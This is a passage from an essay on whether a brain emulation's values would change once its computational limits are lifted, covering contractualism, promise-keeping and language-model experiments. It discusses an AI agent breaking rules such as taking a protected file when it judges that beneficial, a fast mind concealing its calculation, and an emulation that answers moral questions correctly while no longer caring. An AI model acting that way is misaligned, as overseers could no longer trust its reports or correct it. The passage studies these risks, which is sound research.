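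The researchers showed the same routes to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the second program and at 0.76 with those of the first. But each correlation is based on only four scenarios, and the lower one was not statistically significant.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring such a difference in concepts:

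$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $T$ describes what happens after action $a$ in situation $s$, $\tilde T$ describes what the traveller expects to happen, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The number $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step from now is worth relative to the same reward today. Since $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, even a small error in the traveller's expectations can lose a lot of reward when distant rewards are weighted heavily.

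The traveller that went to the wrong goal clearly shows that choices can change while a preference stays the same. But the researchers programmed that preference, so the experiment does not show that human values work this way. The experiment also suggests that removing a limit need not be harmful. According to the theory behind it, people overlook details such as notches because their attention is limited. A traveller with enough attention would notice the notches and reach the goal it preferred.

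If an emulation began to choose differently after an operator lifted a limit, its values might have changed, or it might have noticed something that the original person had missed. To tell which, the operator would need to find out what options the emulation believed it had, as well as what it chose.

### Moral rules as shortcuts

Physical limits could also affect values without changing which things seem alike to people. Griffiths argues that people think as they do because they have limited time and computation. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar account of morality. It proposes that much of everyday morality approximates the agreements people would reach if they could bargain over every decision. Since they can't, they imagine what others would agree to, or reuse the results of earlier agreements as rules.

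Such an agreement differs from one that produces the largest total benefit. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. In a standard theory of bargaining, they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, which is five tokens each.

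Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the choice between careful thought and shortcuts as

$$\max_{m}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

where $m$ is a method of deciding, such as following a rule or imagining a negotiation. The method leads to an arrangement $x_m$, which brings person $i$ a gain of $\Delta u_i$, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. If $C$ falls to zero, the best method is whichever brings the most mutual benefit, however much computation it takes. A simple rule then has no advantage unless it gives the best answer.

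The same researchers tested this trade-off with four language models and 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent might need a protected file from a collaborator whom it can't reach. Models told to reason from rules wrote little and did poorly on these cases but well on the ordinary ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right on both kinds but wrote the most. The researchers partly guaranteed this accuracy by defining the right answer as the one a negotiation would produce. The instructions changed the kind of reasoning as well as its length, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of computation.

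### Whether a mind with free computation would keep its promises

Suppose a person gains an average of 3 units from each promise they keep, but on one occasion in 20, breaking the promise would bring them 10 units more. Someone who worked out the consequences every time, and broke the promise on those occasions, would average 3.5. If working them out takes time and effort worth 2 units, the average falls to 1.5, and it is better to keep every promise without calculating. An emulation with unlimited computation would avoid that loss and average the full 3.5, so it would seem to no longer need the rule.

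That conclusion depends on what the rule is a shortcut for. If it approximates the greatest benefit, more computation will reveal more occasions to break promises. But Levine and colleagues think it approximates an agreement, which binds both sides unless both would release each other from it. With more computation, someone who has promised to help a friend move house could better judge whether the friend would release them. The friend probably would if the person's mother were in hospital, and probably wouldn't if the person just wanted to go to a party instead. The simple rule would gain some exceptions, but most promises would stand.

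Trust is another reason to keep the rule. Suppose the friend gains 2 units from relying on a promise that is kept and loses 50 from relying on one that is broken. If the calculator breaks one promise in 20, each promise is worth

$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$$

to the friend, who does better by not relying on it. Once people know this, they stop making agreements with the calculator, whose average falls from 3.5 to 0. The person who simply keeps promises still gets 3, even when calculation is free.

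In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) explain why people trust those who cooperate without working out what they might lose by it. Someone who doesn't check shows that a large temptation will not sway them.

A mind that foresaw every consequence would foresee the loss of trust from breaking a promise, so it would keep any promise whose breach others might discover. But if it broke promises whenever it was sure of getting away with it, anyone who understood how it worked would still have reason to distrust it. To be fully trusted, it would have to stop calculating whether to keep its promises, and others would have to be able to tell that it had stopped. People can sometimes tell from a friend's hesitation that the friend is calculating. A fast emulation could do the same calculation without a visible pause, so a prompt "yes" would be weaker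 evidence that it hadn't calculated. Its operator might have to provide records of its computation instead.

Some shortcuts also make people kinder than a precise calculation would. Levine and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who treats a visitor from out of town as courteously as a regular customer, because the habit formed with regulars carries over. An owner with computation to spare could easily tell which customers will never return. The courtesy might then disappear if it is only a by-product of a shortcut, but it would last if the owner has come to care about treating people well.

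People seem to keep moral habits that they could reason their way out of. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) takes the persistence of these automatic judgements as a sign that computing capacity alone does not determine how people make moral decisions. A rule that began as a way to save effort can become something a person values for its own sake, and an emulation would inherit both the habit and the value.

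### Drives, upbringing and culture

The contractualist theory also leaves out much of what people care about most. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain parents' sense of duty to their children, since an infant has almost no bargaining power, and they attribute this duty to evolution. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that they understate how many moral judgements fall outside the theory, including those about animals and people not yet born. If these concerns do not come from limited computation, there is no obvious reason they would fade if the limit were removed.

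On one common view, values rest on innate drives. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a standard account of motivation in which people, like other learners, have a basic capacity to evaluate experiences as positive or negative. If values grow out of that capacity, an emulation that preserved it would keep caring about much the same things even if its wiring became less modular. The capacity still needs a representation of the situation to evaluate. A parent's love for a child might be innate, but whether the parent feels something similar for a stranger's child probably depends on how alike the two children seem.

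Upbringing and culture may shape human values more than drives or wiring do. Children learn many rules that have been passed down, often without hearing the reasons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* attributes people's ability to cooperate partly to the brain's architecture, but it also notes that identical twins can lead very different lives and that a replica of a brain might behave in unintended ways if it received different inputs. An emulation would live in unusual surroundings from its first day, so if its values changed, the cause could easily be its new life rather than the missing constraints. To separate the two, an operator could run two copies in the same surroundings and lift the constraints in only one.

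### What language models show

Language models reproduce many human moral judgements even though their training normally includes no biological wiring cost. Wynn and colleagues also gave their task to nine language models, listing the rewards for earlier choices in the prompt. Most models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the worst averaged about three. But similarity ratings from three versions of GPT-4 correlated only 0.30 to 0.40 with people's. A model can evidently choose well among everyday actions even when its judgements of which actions are similar don't closely match people's.

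The result is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. Developers had trained these models extensively to match human preferences, so many of the actions were probably familiar, and the argument is about unfamiliar cases. Nearly perfect scores also left little room for differences in similarity to matter, though a weak correlation with reward remained (0.1). The similarity ratings came from asking each model how related two descriptions were, and its answers may not reflect its internal representations of them. Because the models learned from human text, the brain's physical constraints may still have helped shape the judgements they reproduce.

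### Representing a value and being moved by it

A successful con artist has to know what other people consider honest, and uses that knowledge to deceive them. Someone can therefore represent a value, in the sense of being able to tell what accords with it, without holding it, which requires that the value affect what they do, even to their own disadvantage.

The mathematics behind Wynn and colleagues' learner makes the difference exact. In their analysis, the learner predicts ratings for new actions as

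$$\hat y = K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the ratings of the familiar actions, $K$ the similarities among them, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. If we reverse the sign of every rating in $y$, every prediction in $\hat y$ changes sign too. The same human-like similarities that help a learner find the most moral action would help it equally well to find the least moral one.

The text-length control supports the same conclusion. When rewarded for choosing long descriptions, a learner with human similarities learned to do so on the familiar actions, averaging 70 out of 100 for length. The reward determined what the learner pursued, and its similarities affected how well it learned.

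An emulation's values could therefore fail in two ways. It might still care about other people's suffering but no longer recognize some cases of it, or it might recognize every case but no longer care. An operator could probably detect the first problem by asking the emulation questions about right and wrong, but an emulation with the second problem could answer them all as the original person would. To detect the second problem, the operator would have to observe what the emulation gives up to help others.

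Lifting physical limits could in principle make an emulated brain's code less precise, which might blur the difference between two situations. It could also remove a motive, but through a different cause, such as a change in the connections through which judgements influence action. For example, a fast new connection might weaken an inherited synapse that helped turn the recognition of someone's distress into an urge to help. The emulation might then still describe the distress accurately but do less about it.
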